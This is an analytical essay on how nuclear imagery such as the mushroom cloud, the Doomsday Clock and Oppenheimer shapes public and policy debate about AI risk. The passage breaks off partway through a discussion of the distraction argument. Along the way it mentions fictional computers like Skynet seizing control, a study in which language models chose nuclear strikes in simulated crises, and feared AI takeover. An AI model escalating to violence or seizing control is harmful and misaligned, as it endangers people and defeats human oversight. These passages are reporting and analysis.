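# Apocalyptic metaphors in public discussion of AI: the mushroom cloud and its effect on debate

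## How the mushroom cloud came to stand for AI risk

Apocalyptic metaphors describe or depict a subject in terms of the end of the world. Many of those used in public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) come from nuclear weapons: the mushroom cloud, the Doomsday Clock, the Manhattan Project (the American program that built the first atomic bombs) and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who ran its laboratory at Los Alamos. People who use this imagery usually mean to convey existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Critics object that it draws attention away from harm AI systems already cause, such as fraud and biased decisions, and from ordinary uses such as translation and medical diagnosis. Defenders of the imagery answer that the danger is real and that warning of it doesn't reduce attention to these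 other subjects.

People have likened AI to many things besides nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, mention a University of Cambridge list of 55 analogies. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, names electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but judges that the nuclear comparison has "won out". Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and also found the comparison especially common in academic, policy and public debate.

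### The photographs

A mushroom cloud forms when an explosion leaves very hot gas near the ground. The gas rises, pulling dust and smoke up behind it into a stem, and spreads sideways into a cap once it is as dense as the air around it. Volcanoes and large chemical explosions also make these clouds, but photographs from 1945 and the years after tied the shape to the atomic bomb.

The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, took place in secret in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945. OODA Loop's *American tech companies need to help build AI weaponry* recounts that an onlooker described the blast as "brilliant purple" and that the thunder seemed to linger. Most people know the early explosions through black-and-white stills, which capture neither the color nor the sound. Three weeks later American airmen photographed the clouds over Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In July 1946 the American military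 exploded two more bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, this time in front of invited reporters and hundreds of cameras. Further tests in Nevada and the Pacific produced more mushroom clouds until 1963, when a treaty moved American, British and Soviet testing underground.

In 1945, pictures of the mushroom cloud recorded the destruction of a city. Once the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough hydrogen bombs to destroy the other, a single cloud could stand for a war that nobody would survive. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) ends with a series of mushroom clouds from old test footage, and audiences understood without explanation that the world was ending.

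The picture leaves out much of what happened, however. It shows a single event that took place at an exact time and place and was over in minutes. The camera is miles away, and there are no people in the frame. The best-known view of Nagasaki shows hardly any sign of a city, although the bomb killed roughly 70,000 people there by the end of the year. The Japanese photographer Yosuke Yamahata walked through Nagasaki the day after the bombing and photographed the dead and injured, but American occupation authorities restricted the publication of such images in Japan, and few readers anywhere saw them before 1952. The picture of the cloud also leaves out everything that happened slowly, from the years of industrial work that produced the bomb to the cancers that followed it. The Navy moved Bikini's 167 inhabitants to another island before the tests there, and no photograph of the explosions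 shows any trace of them.

The mushroom cloud fits AI risk reasonably well for some people who fear extinction, because they imagine a sudden catastrophe, but it represents gradual damage badly. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, objects to equating AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear strike. It proposes a closer comparison with nuclear winter, the long cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause. *The Sky Did Not Burn*, from Arrowsmith Press, describes a worry that a photograph of an explosion cannot represent, whether or not the worry is justified. Its author grew up in fear of the bomb, but the bomb stayed outside the mind, whereas AI learns a person's habits and offers to do the thinking.

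### Picture, metaphor, analogy, frame

People who argue about this imagery often treat four different things as one. The first is the picture, which contains no claim about AI. *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023), an episode of the American business news program Marketplace, appeared online under a photograph of Baker, the second Bikini test, which threw up a vast column of seawater. The photograph records that explosion, and only the headline beside it connects it with AI.

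A metaphor presents one thing as another without stating how the two are alike. One example is the title of Torenberg's (2026) essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*. Readers have to work out who corresponds to Oppenheimer and what corresponds to the bomb. A photograph can also serve as a metaphor when an editor puts it above a story about chatbots, so "apocalyptic metaphor" covers pictures as well as words.

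A writer who draws an analogy states the points of likeness and reasons from them. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) asks why many people at leading AI companies keep working toward a superintelligent AI when they think it might destroy civilization. Tallarita looks in Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for the reasons the physicists kept working, finds some of the same reasons among AI developers today, and concludes that somebody will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. Tallarita also acknowledges some differences between the two cases. A reader can dispute any of these steps, which isn't possible with a three-word title. An analogy may be useful even where the cases differ, since, as Hatz points out, finding that a successful nuclear policy doesn't suit AI is itself a lesson.

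A frame emphasizes some aspects of a subject over others, and it can do so without imagery. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. This comparison presents AI as a threat to survival and leaves out its uses in offices and hospitals. A statement comparing AI to electricity and the printing press would have framed it differently, and both statements could be true.

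### From a machine that fires the bomb to a machine that resembles it

The films that first joined computers to nuclear war showed machines getting hold of actual weapons, rather than using the bomb as a metaphor. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) names *The Invisible Boy* (1957) as arguably the first of these films. In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), an American defense computer and its Soviet counterpart join forces and rule humanity by threatening to launch missiles. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager starts a military computer playing a war game that it cannot distinguish from a real war. *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, came out the same year. *The Terminator* (1984) introduced Skynet, a defense network that starts a nuclear war to exterminate people. Recent *Mission: Impossible* films reuse the plot.

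News reports still draw on that plot. In February 2026 the *New York Post* reported that "bloodthirsty" AI models were more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. The headline was based on a King's College London study in which language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots, acted in simulated international crises and resorted to nuclear weapons 95% of the time. The commentary in AI Frontiers treats the headline as accurate and attributes the attention it received to the long habit of telling stories about AI and the bomb together. It describes the scenario as remote, on the grounds that no political leader would hand over such a decision.

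During 2023 a second use spread alongside this one, in which the bomb stood for AI itself. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* (Andersen, 2023), published in *The Atlantic* that May, contains both. The article is about the literal danger of automating the command of nuclear forces. Andersen also writes that no technology since the atomic bomb has so "inspired the apocalyptic imagination", a comparison that would hold even if no nuclear weapons remained.

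The statement on extinction risk, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, followed at the end of the month. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a single sentence, they called for making "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, and gave pandemics and nuclear war as examples of other risks on that scale. Taken literally, the sentence compares priorities. It does not claim that AI would kill the way a bomb does, and pandemics do not kill that way either. But commentators focused on nuclear war. Klyman and Piliero cite the sentence as an early case of the nuclear analogy, along with Elon Musk's remark that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons.

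Magazines also helped link AI to the atomic bomb. *Time* put the words "The End of Humanity" on its cover of June 12, 2023. Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* came out in July, and within days Marketplace was describing the comparison with AI as unavoidable. In September, *New York* magazine headlined its profile of OpenAI's chief executive "Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age". Altman had encouraged the association. Siegler, a technology writer who would like people to stop using the nuclear analogy, lists Altman's own talk of the Manhattan Project first among its sources, ahead of the magazines.

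Oppenheimer is a different sort of symbol from the mushroom cloud, because comparisons with him are about one person's conscience and the photograph of the cloud has no people in it. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, recount an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he worried about ending up like Oppenheimer. Hassabis neither accepted nor rejected the comparison and argued for an international institution to govern AI. Torenberg opens with the scene in Nolan's film where Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands and President Truman retorts that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. Truman's reply shifts responsibility from the inventor to the government, which differs from the moral that most magazine profiles draw.

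The imagery does not always carry a warning. The piece that OODA Loop carried opens with the Trinity test and Oppenheimer's hope that the bomb might bring lasting peace, but its title is a call for American technology companies to help build AI weapons. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, from the Modern War Institute at West Point, treats the July 1945 test as the standard reference point for people who wonder whether superintelligence will change world affairs as abruptly, and examines how suitable the comparison is. Trinity gives them a specific date for such a change, which AI has so far lacked.

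### The Doomsday Clock

The other familiar emblem is a drawing of a clock. Scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1947 the magazine put a clock face on its cover with the hands close to midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. According to a press release reposted by ZNetwork, the *Bulletin*'s Science and Security Board now decides the time each year in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The time reflects the panel's judgment rather than a formula.

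On January 27, 2026, the board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 seconds to 85 seconds before midnight, closer than ever. AI Frontiers notes that the Clock stood at 12 minutes after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties and climate change alongside AI and disinformation, and the press release adds biological threats. The AI Frontiers commentary is therefore too narrow in attributing the new setting to fear of AI in nuclear decision-making. Nobody outside the board can tell how much of the four-second move, if any, was due to AI.

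The announcement's section on AI is calmer than the Clock itself. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) calls AI "a significant and disruptive technology", notes the rapid growth of investment, and mentions worries about accuracy and the tendency of language models to "hallucinate" (make things up). Yet a passage that Science Japan quotes from the 2026 statement includes the "potential threat" of AI in a list that ends with "other apocalyptic dangers". The Clock thus covers both unreliable software and the end of civilization. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI* (2026) names AI before climate change and nuclear war in its headline, but the report itself begins with nuclear war and leaves AI until last.

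The Doomsday Clock is a more flexible metaphor than the mushroom cloud, which shows an explosion that nobody can now prevent. The Clock's hands can move backward, as they did by several minutes at the end of the Cold War. It can also represent several dangers at once, including slow ones.

### An essay under the Nagasaki cloud

The mushroom cloud can remain as an illustration even when a writer rejects the nuclear analogy for AI. *Infinite Friction*, subtitled "Why the Nuclear Analogy Is Wrong for AI", appeared on September 27, 2026, as a guest post on Watts Up With That?, a blog best known for disputing climate science. According to its summary line, stability between countries with powerful AI will not come from a static balance of power of the kind that governments negotiated under nuclear doctrines. Above that line is a photograph with the file name "Nuclear mushroom cloud of Fat Man".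 Fat Man was the bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki.

The page's code sets the mushroom cloud as the image that social networks display when somebody shares the article. A person scrolling past would see a large photograph of a nuclear explosion and a headline containing the words "nuclear" and "AI". Within hours, Rashid's Blog's *Infinite Friction* (2026), on a site for geography students, reproduced the headline, the photograph and the summary sentence, with a link to the rest. Visitors who did not follow the link saw the full photograph but only one sentence of the argument against the comparison.

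The author may not have chosen the mushroom cloud. On the same day, the conservative site WorldNetDaily ran what is evidently the same essay, with a summary about the same "plateau" and "balance of power", and credited it to Garrison Moratto of the syndication service Real Clear Wire. *Why the nuclear analogy is wrong for artificial intelligence* (Moratto, 2026) has no cloud at the top, because WorldNetDaily's editors used a stock photograph of a transparent mannequin instead. The photograph's file name, which readers don't see on the page, includes the apocalyptic phrase "image of the beast", from the Book of Revelation.

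This is only one essay, and its nuclear photograph is a fair illustration because nuclear weapons are part of its subject. There is also no evidence here of what readers took from the image. Still, the example suggests why the mushroom cloud keeps appearing. Software has no visible form, so an editor who needs a picture for an article about AI must use a picture of something else. Most such pictures show robots, mannequins or glowing brains, which don't convey danger as quickly as the cloud does.

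Other editors have illustrated pieces on the nuclear analogy without a mushroom cloud. Two days after Moratto's essay came out, the defense magazine *War on the Rocks* ran Gibbons's criticism of the analogy with a photograph that, according to its file name, shows Oppenheimer with two other people. For an October podcast on the same theme, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), the magazine used a picture from Midjourney, an AI image generator.

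## What the nuclear comparison is used to argue, and where it fails

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want action on AI, but they disagree about what kind. Some cite the bomb to show how great the danger is. Others use it to argue for a government crash program, an international inspectorate, a standoff between rival powers, or more restraint from the people who build AI. These arguments draw on different parts of nuclear history, so an objection that defeats one may not apply to the others.

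### AI ranked with nuclear war

The 2023 statement on extinction risk grouped AI with nuclear war without saying how the two are alike. Later writers have described specific similarities. Chakravorti (2026) argued in *Foreign Policy* in March that AI belongs beside nuclear weapons, and that people are too quick to compare it with electrification and the Industrial Revolution. The similarities Chakravorti lists include risks that spread through whole systems, a need for coordination, and early years full of brinkmanship. They also include market speculation and inadequate institutions, which few people would associate with a mushroom cloud.

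Ranking AI with nuclear weapons encourages governments to treat it as a matter for heads of state and to take large precautions before anything has gone badly wrong, but it doesn't specify which precautions. Maness (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, urged readers of the conservative site Townhall to apply the lessons of nuclear policy to AI and to keep humans accountable for it. Writers on the left make much the same argument but disagree with conservatives about what those lessons are.

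The political scientist John Mueller, who has long argued that people exaggerate the nuclear danger, uses the comparison to argue against alarm about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compares the claim that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade with older prophecies. After the First World War, a British prime minister predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilization, but armies hardly used the chemical weapons that had inspired the fear in the Second World War. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" toward a nuclear third world war.

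*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the persistence of such fears partly to films made after 1945. Films from *The Day the Earth Stood Still* to *Godzilla* taught audiences that uncontrolled science endangers humanity, a lesson that is unhelpful today, according to the essay. It also cites a loss of faith in democracies' ability to manage change after the September 11 attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and several lost wars.

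A failed prophecy may still have described a real danger. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46% chance of reaching 2026 without one. The absence of such a war therefore doesn't show whether people exaggerated the danger or got lucky. Mueller's examples are strong evidence against Morgenthau, who left no room for doubt, but much weaker evidence against somebody who puts the risk from AI at 10%. The CSIS explanation has a similar limit, since a belief that people picked up from *Dr. Strangelove* could still be true. None of this is a reason to accept the 10% figure, since nobody can calculate the danger from AI the way physicists could calculate what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city.

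### The Manhattan Project as a race

American officials have mostly used the comparison to argue for speed. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to obtain advanced AI. Gibbons quotes this recommendation and reports that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, while visiting Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which grew out of the original project. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* quotes a social media post from Wright's department: "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN".

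The Manhattan Project is an attractive precedent for people seeking large budgets because it succeeded and, in its peak year, cost about 0.4% of US GDP. President Trump invoked it again in the November 2025 executive order that set up the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. The order uses the nuclear comparison to promote a beneficial use of AI, without any warning.

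Even people who want to win the AI race draw different lessons from the Manhattan Project. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) credits the project's success to talent and steady research funding, and argues that China has learned this while the United States risks forgetting it. That argument supports universities and patient investment, whereas the commission's phrase suggests a short, intense effort.

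An essay in Common Dreams, a progressive news site, uses the same history to argue against racing. The atomic scientists kept working because they feared that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but the essay argues that this threat had largely faded before the project ended. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. That July, 70 scientists signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard asking the United States to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima within weeks. On this reading, the race continued after the enemy that prompted it was defeated, and a second such project "may well push us over the edge".

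Hatz finds that scholars broadly agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy and is not a particular weapon. Many prefer the term "technology race". Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues that combines the logic of a nuclear arms race with that of a patent race. In this model, spending on safety can increase the overall risk if it encourages a competitor to deploy an immature system sooner, and closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Ord, also included in Hatz's review, looked at how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. If an AI project with equally tight security leaked secrets at the same rate, rivals would stay close behind, leaving the leader little time to make its system safe.

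Supporters of a race can answer that this time the rival is real and won't surrender halfway through. Some accept every warning about extinction. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, calls for a "techno-eschatological war philosophy" (eschatology concerns the end of the world) that would help the free world win the race and survive the existential risks the winner would still face. It also argues that the military should explain those risks differently from nuclear weapons. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* quotes a scenario, popular among defense intellectuals, in which officials worry that some AI systems will "go rogue" but carry on because they believe stopping would mean a catastrophic loss to China.

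People use the nuclear comparison to argue both for racing to develop AI and for stopping. The Glittering Eye's *Is Artificial Intelligence Like Nuclear Weapons?* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks that treating AI like nuclear weapons means letting the United States get ahead and then hoping it can enforce "OK enough" norms on everybody else. He prefers this to an agreement among all nations to halt some or all AI development. But people who want a halt also cite nuclear history. Angry Planet mentions the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman as someone who draws a case for cooperation from the nuclear arms race.

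One side most fears that a rival will get the technology first, while the other most fears that anybody will get it. A photograph of a mushroom cloud doesn't show whose bomb it was, so it can't help a reader choose between the two sides.

### An atomic agency for AI

Other people point to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for governing AI. The agency was founded in 1957, after President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), from the London policy institute Chatham House, explains that the agency promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects power plants and research reactors to make sure that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material toward making them. Horowitz and Kahn report that Altman and others at OpenAI have called for an AI regulator on the scale of the IAEA, and that Hassabis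 cited the agency as a guide when asked about Oppenheimer. Chatham House also lists the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, as a supporter.

The idea of an AI agency modelled on the IAEA understandably appeals to the heads of AI companies. The IAEA is meant to promote nuclear technology as well as police it, so an AI equivalent would let their companies keep building.

Horowitz and Kahn give the fullest account of why nuclear-style controls might not work for AI. They describe the system for controlling nuclear technology as an export cartel, in which a few countries control the materials, supply them for power stations and refuse them to anybody who wants a bomb. This is possible because a nuclear chain reaction requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are scarce. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the best chips,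 and it relies on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. A finished model is also software, which people can copy indefinitely.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a country gains from AI by degrees, depending on how good its systems are. They stress that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy and its most important effect on world politics has been the bomb. A single agency for AI would therefore have to cover bank loans, product safety and weapon testing. Horowitz and Kahn would leave these to the bodies that already handle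 them, using the US Food and Drug Administration and the international organizations for aviation and telecommunications as models.

They also argue that pursuing an "IAEA for AI" takes time and energy away from more practical work, but they don't name a practical measure that lost support this way. Chatham House similarly complains that the parallel with nuclear weapons "is distorting the conversation about regulation".

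Many of the scholars Hatz reviews already concede the point about software and focus on hardware. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can count and track chips because they are physical objects from a few suppliers. They acknowledge that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for an inspector to detect, and that nuclear history has no parallel to the release of a trained model. Baker studied how well governments verified nuclear agreements and concluded that verification may be manageable for AI if governments develop the methods in advance.

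Horowitz and Kahn also allow an important exception. They write that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, and then AI would have a threshold like the bomb's, though in June 2025 they called the concept ambiguous and unproven. But OpenAI's leaders made their 2023 proposal in a post specifically about governing superintelligence, so the two sides are partly discussing different technologies. Sending international inspectors to the few sites capable of training the most powerful models is more reasonable than sending them to every office with a chatbot, which would be absurd. The objection about bank loans doesn't apply to inspecting those few sites.

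Inspection would still be difficult. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws warnings for AI agreements from arms control. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on a ban on all nuclear tests differed only in how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty they signed that summer left underground tests legal. An underground explosion at least shakes the earth, whereas a data center looks much the same from outside whatever its computers are doing.

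Diplomats can also borrow more modest measures from the Cold War, when governments that didn't trust each other set up hotlines and gave notice of missile tests. These measures reduced the chance of a misunderstanding without requiring anyone to disarm. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, considers the prospects for such measures after a White House visit by Xi Jinping in September 2026 that had AI on its agenda. LaRoche and Panda think that governments should start with domestic regulation. In their view, it is both harder and more urgent than an international framework, as it was with nuclear weapons.

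### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Hatz summarizes, adapt the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction to AI. Under that doctrine, neither superpower attacks, because the other would have enough weapons left to destroy it in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, no country tries to dominate the world with superintelligence, because its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They might hack into the project or, in the extreme case, bomb the data centers. Alongside this restraint, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that the United States become more competitive in AI and keep dangerous systems away from rogue actors.

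MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction in its timing. A large nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, and retaliation comes after it. MAIM requires a government to recognize a decisive advance in another country's laboratories and act before it is complete. A government that misjudged the evidence might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If the other country had nuclear weapons, an attack on its data centers could start the nuclear war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

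Deterrence theory can also lead to the opposite policy from MAIM, which keeps the peace by leaving data centers open to attack. Baum and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each protected essential AI infrastructure by threatening to retaliate against attacks on it.

Moratto does not expect a balance of power to bring stability, and instead looks for it in control "of the continuum". This seems to mean staying ahead as the technology advances. If so, the argument again implies a race.

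One point in MAIM's favor is that agreements between the superpowers did depend on mutual vulnerability. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI until those powers share some understanding of what would count as stability. MAIM is an attempt to describe such stability, and its critics can use the terms of nuclear strategy to identify exactly where it fails.

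### Oppenheimer and the president

Comparisons with Oppenheimer concern what individuals owe to everyone else. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the lesson from the Manhattan Project that scientists have "considerable influence and agency" and a matching moral and political responsibility. Some of the bomb's makers reached a similar view and founded an organization to act on it in November 1945. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on what the nuclear age can teach about AI, restates their belief that people with technical training must make sure their work serves good ends.

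The history offers limited support for the claim about influence. Before the bomb existed, Szilard tried to persuade other physicists to keep their research on fission secret. Grace, whose study Hatz cites, judges that these efforts had limited or ambiguous success. The July 1945 petition didn't stop the bombings. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory that built the bomb, but the government decided whether to use it.

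Experts may also have mixed motives. *Strange Stability* (2026), an essay about a book of the same name by the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson, notes that many of the book's topics could apply to the AI debate in 2026. In Wilson's account, Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning publicly for arms control and working privately for weapons manufacturers. People with a stake in a technology can be right about its dangers, but those who profit from building it are under pressure to find reasons to continue, and appeals to conscience don't reduce that pressure.

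Gibbons instead compares the heads of AI companies, such as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, with the US president. They make decisions about releasing AI models that, in Gibbons's view, could eventually harm millions, while the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. An aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase used to give that order, and the president carries a card called the "biscuit" as proof of identity. Polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limits on it. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree.

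Unlike the Oppenheimer comparison, this one leads to a practical conclusion: if too much depends on one person, the remedy is to require a second signature or an outside review, whatever that person's character. It also fits company heads better than the usual comparison to Oppenheimer, who could not have decided to drop the bomb. A company head can decide to release a model, and so has some of Oppenheimer's role and some of Truman's.

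Gibbons acknowledges the main limit of the comparison, which is that a missile kills people within half an hour of the order, while a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it. Another limit is that company heads answer to boards, investors and courts. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but took him back within a week, after most of the staff threatened to leave. That episode can be cited on either side, because the board had the formal power to overrule the chief executive but could not make its decision last.

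### What scholars do with the comparison

Hatz's review is the most systematic defense of the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace". Hatz then scanned titles, abstracts and introductions, and followed up references. To be included, a work had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear record. Hatz excluded works that paid too little attention to a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed extending existing law to AI weapons. The remaining 43 works include journal articles, preprints and policy reports.

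These rules affect the findings. A critic who thinks the comparison useless has little reason to study a nuclear case in depth, so the sample leans toward people who found the exercise worthwhile and were likely to report learning something from it.

Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address. Some examine the early years of the atomic age, when scientists knew that a bomb was possible and governments had not yet decided how to control one. Others deal with rivalry between states, as MAIM does, or with international institutions and treaties. A newer group concerns safety regulation within countries and draws on nuclear power stations rather than weapons. These works cover how regulators oversee reactors, how the law assigns liability for an accident, and how operators report near misses. Wasil and colleagues, for instance, would require AI developers to show that certain risks stay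 below a fixed threshold, which is a basic principle of modern nuclear safety.

Hatz calls this last group "quite optimistic". None of its proposals depends on the image of a mushroom cloud. A system for reporting accidents could also record present harms such as biased decisions, so at least one use of the nuclear comparison can draw attention to the subjects that apocalyptic metaphors supposedly push aside.

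The review's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI is not much like the bomb. Theories of deterrence and arms control give scholars shared concepts for describing rivalry over AI, including how it differs from the Cold War. Past failures offer warnings, such as Ord's about secrecy. The comparison also helps people imagine a wider range of policies. In the 1940s, statesmen seriously discussed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body, which makes it easier to propose something as drastic for AI.

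Many of the scholars in the review agree with Horowitz and Kahn that nobody should simply copy the IAEA. The disagreement is about drastic proposals. Hatz values the nuclear precedent because it makes such proposals possible to discuss, while Horowitz and Kahn think it inflates expectations of what international control could achieve. Both describe much the same effect, and whether it is good depends on whether any of the proposals could work.

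Another weakness the scholars acknowledge is that nuclear history happened only once. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without the Non-Proliferation Treaty to see how many countries would have built bombs. Hatz adds that the best analogy may change faster than scholars can publish. Earlier studies often focused on the 1940s, while recent ones more often compare AI with later periods of treaties and regulation.

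A defense of scholarly comparisons between AI and the bomb doesn't automatically apply to slogans. A researcher has a whole paper to explain how the two differ, but when an official says "Manhattan Project 2", listeners hear only the similarity.

### Nuclear winter instead of nuclear war

Another response is to keep the nuclear comparison but compare AI to nuclear winter instead of a sudden attack, as Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack proposed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). According to a summary by Stanford's CISAC, they trace the picture of a sudden attack to the early Cold War, before people saw nuclear threats as more complex. They argue that AI resembles nuclear winter because the damage would come from failures that spread unpredictably from one global system to another.

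Critics of the nuclear comparison object partly because they find it inaccurate. AI-generated disinformation already breeds distrust, social media algorithms increase polarization, and synthetic media make it harder to agree on what is real, but none of these harms resembles an explosion. Critics also worry about the comparison's effect on policy, because all-or-nothing thinking contributed to some of the most dangerous dynamics of the nuclear arms race and might do so again.

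The proposal has an advantage over most criticism of apocalyptic metaphors because it includes present harms in the same story as global catastrophe, so readers don't have to choose between them. But nuclear winter begins with a nuclear war, when everyone would know that something terrible had happened. The gradual loss of trust that Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack describe has no such moment. The proposal also would not persuade people who fear that a superintelligent AI might seize control quickly, since they think a sudden catastrophe is the correct picture. A practical drawback is that there is no photograph of nuclear winter, because it has never happened.

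### More nuclear metaphors or fewer

Two essays from late September 2026 seem from their titles to take opposite sides. *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (Kluth, 2026), a column for Bloomberg Opinion, argues that Cold War thinking about nuclear weapons offers lessons that can help people understand the threat from AI. Its title implies that the panic already exists and lacks nuclear metaphors, whereas the usual complaint is that the metaphors cause the panic.

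This argument has some merit. Strategists and diplomats spent decades thinking about how to live with weapons that they could neither use nor abolish. They learned to distinguish deliberate attack from accident, and to ask which weapons would tempt a frightened government to strike first. A debate that consists of predictions of doom and denials of it would benefit from these distinctions. But they come from the study of nuclear strategy, and a reader won't learn them just from seeing a picture of an explosion.

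Eight days later, Gibbons argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The essay identifies three subjects that earlier discussions had neglected: who has the authority to act, how nuclear safety compares with AI safety, and how talk of a Manhattan Project affects policy. Gibbons doesn't reject the analogy entirely, and the essay itself develops a comparison with presidential authority. Gibbons also doesn't think people worry too much about AI. The essay mentions experts' warnings about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, market manipulation and an AI takeover of the internet, and it calls for giving the American government space and time to deal with such threats, which a race would not provide.

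Gibbons and Kluth could therefore agree on a good deal. Both see lessons in nuclear history, and a person could accept Kluth's case for Cold War thinking but wish Wright had chosen a different phrase.

Officials' use of the analogy is easier to establish than its effect on policy. The commission and the Energy Department invoked the Manhattan Project to justify a race. But the United States had commercial and military reasons to compete with China over AI anyway, and officials may have chosen the comparison because it suited a policy they already favored. To show that the comparison influenced them, a critic would have to find a decision that would have gone differently without it.

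## The argument that apocalyptic talk crowds out other subjects

Many critics of apocalyptic metaphors argue that attention to the end of the world leaves less for other AI issues, a claim that researchers call the distraction hypothesis. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophical analysis of such claims, quotes the interview.

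Mitchell made the point in a sentence, but the full argument needs four premises:

1. Attention is limited, so time spent on one subject is not available for another.
2. Apocalyptic talk takes a large share of the attention that AI receives.
3. That share comes from a particular subject that deserves more attention than it gets.
4. The loss has consequences, such as a weaker law or a useful product that arrives late.

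Attention is limited in some places. A Senate committee has only so many hearing days, and a front page has room for one lead story. But the total attention people give to AI can grow. It rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and much of the added attention must have shifted from subjects unrelated to AI. For example, an article about human extinction may have replaced one about cryptocurrency.

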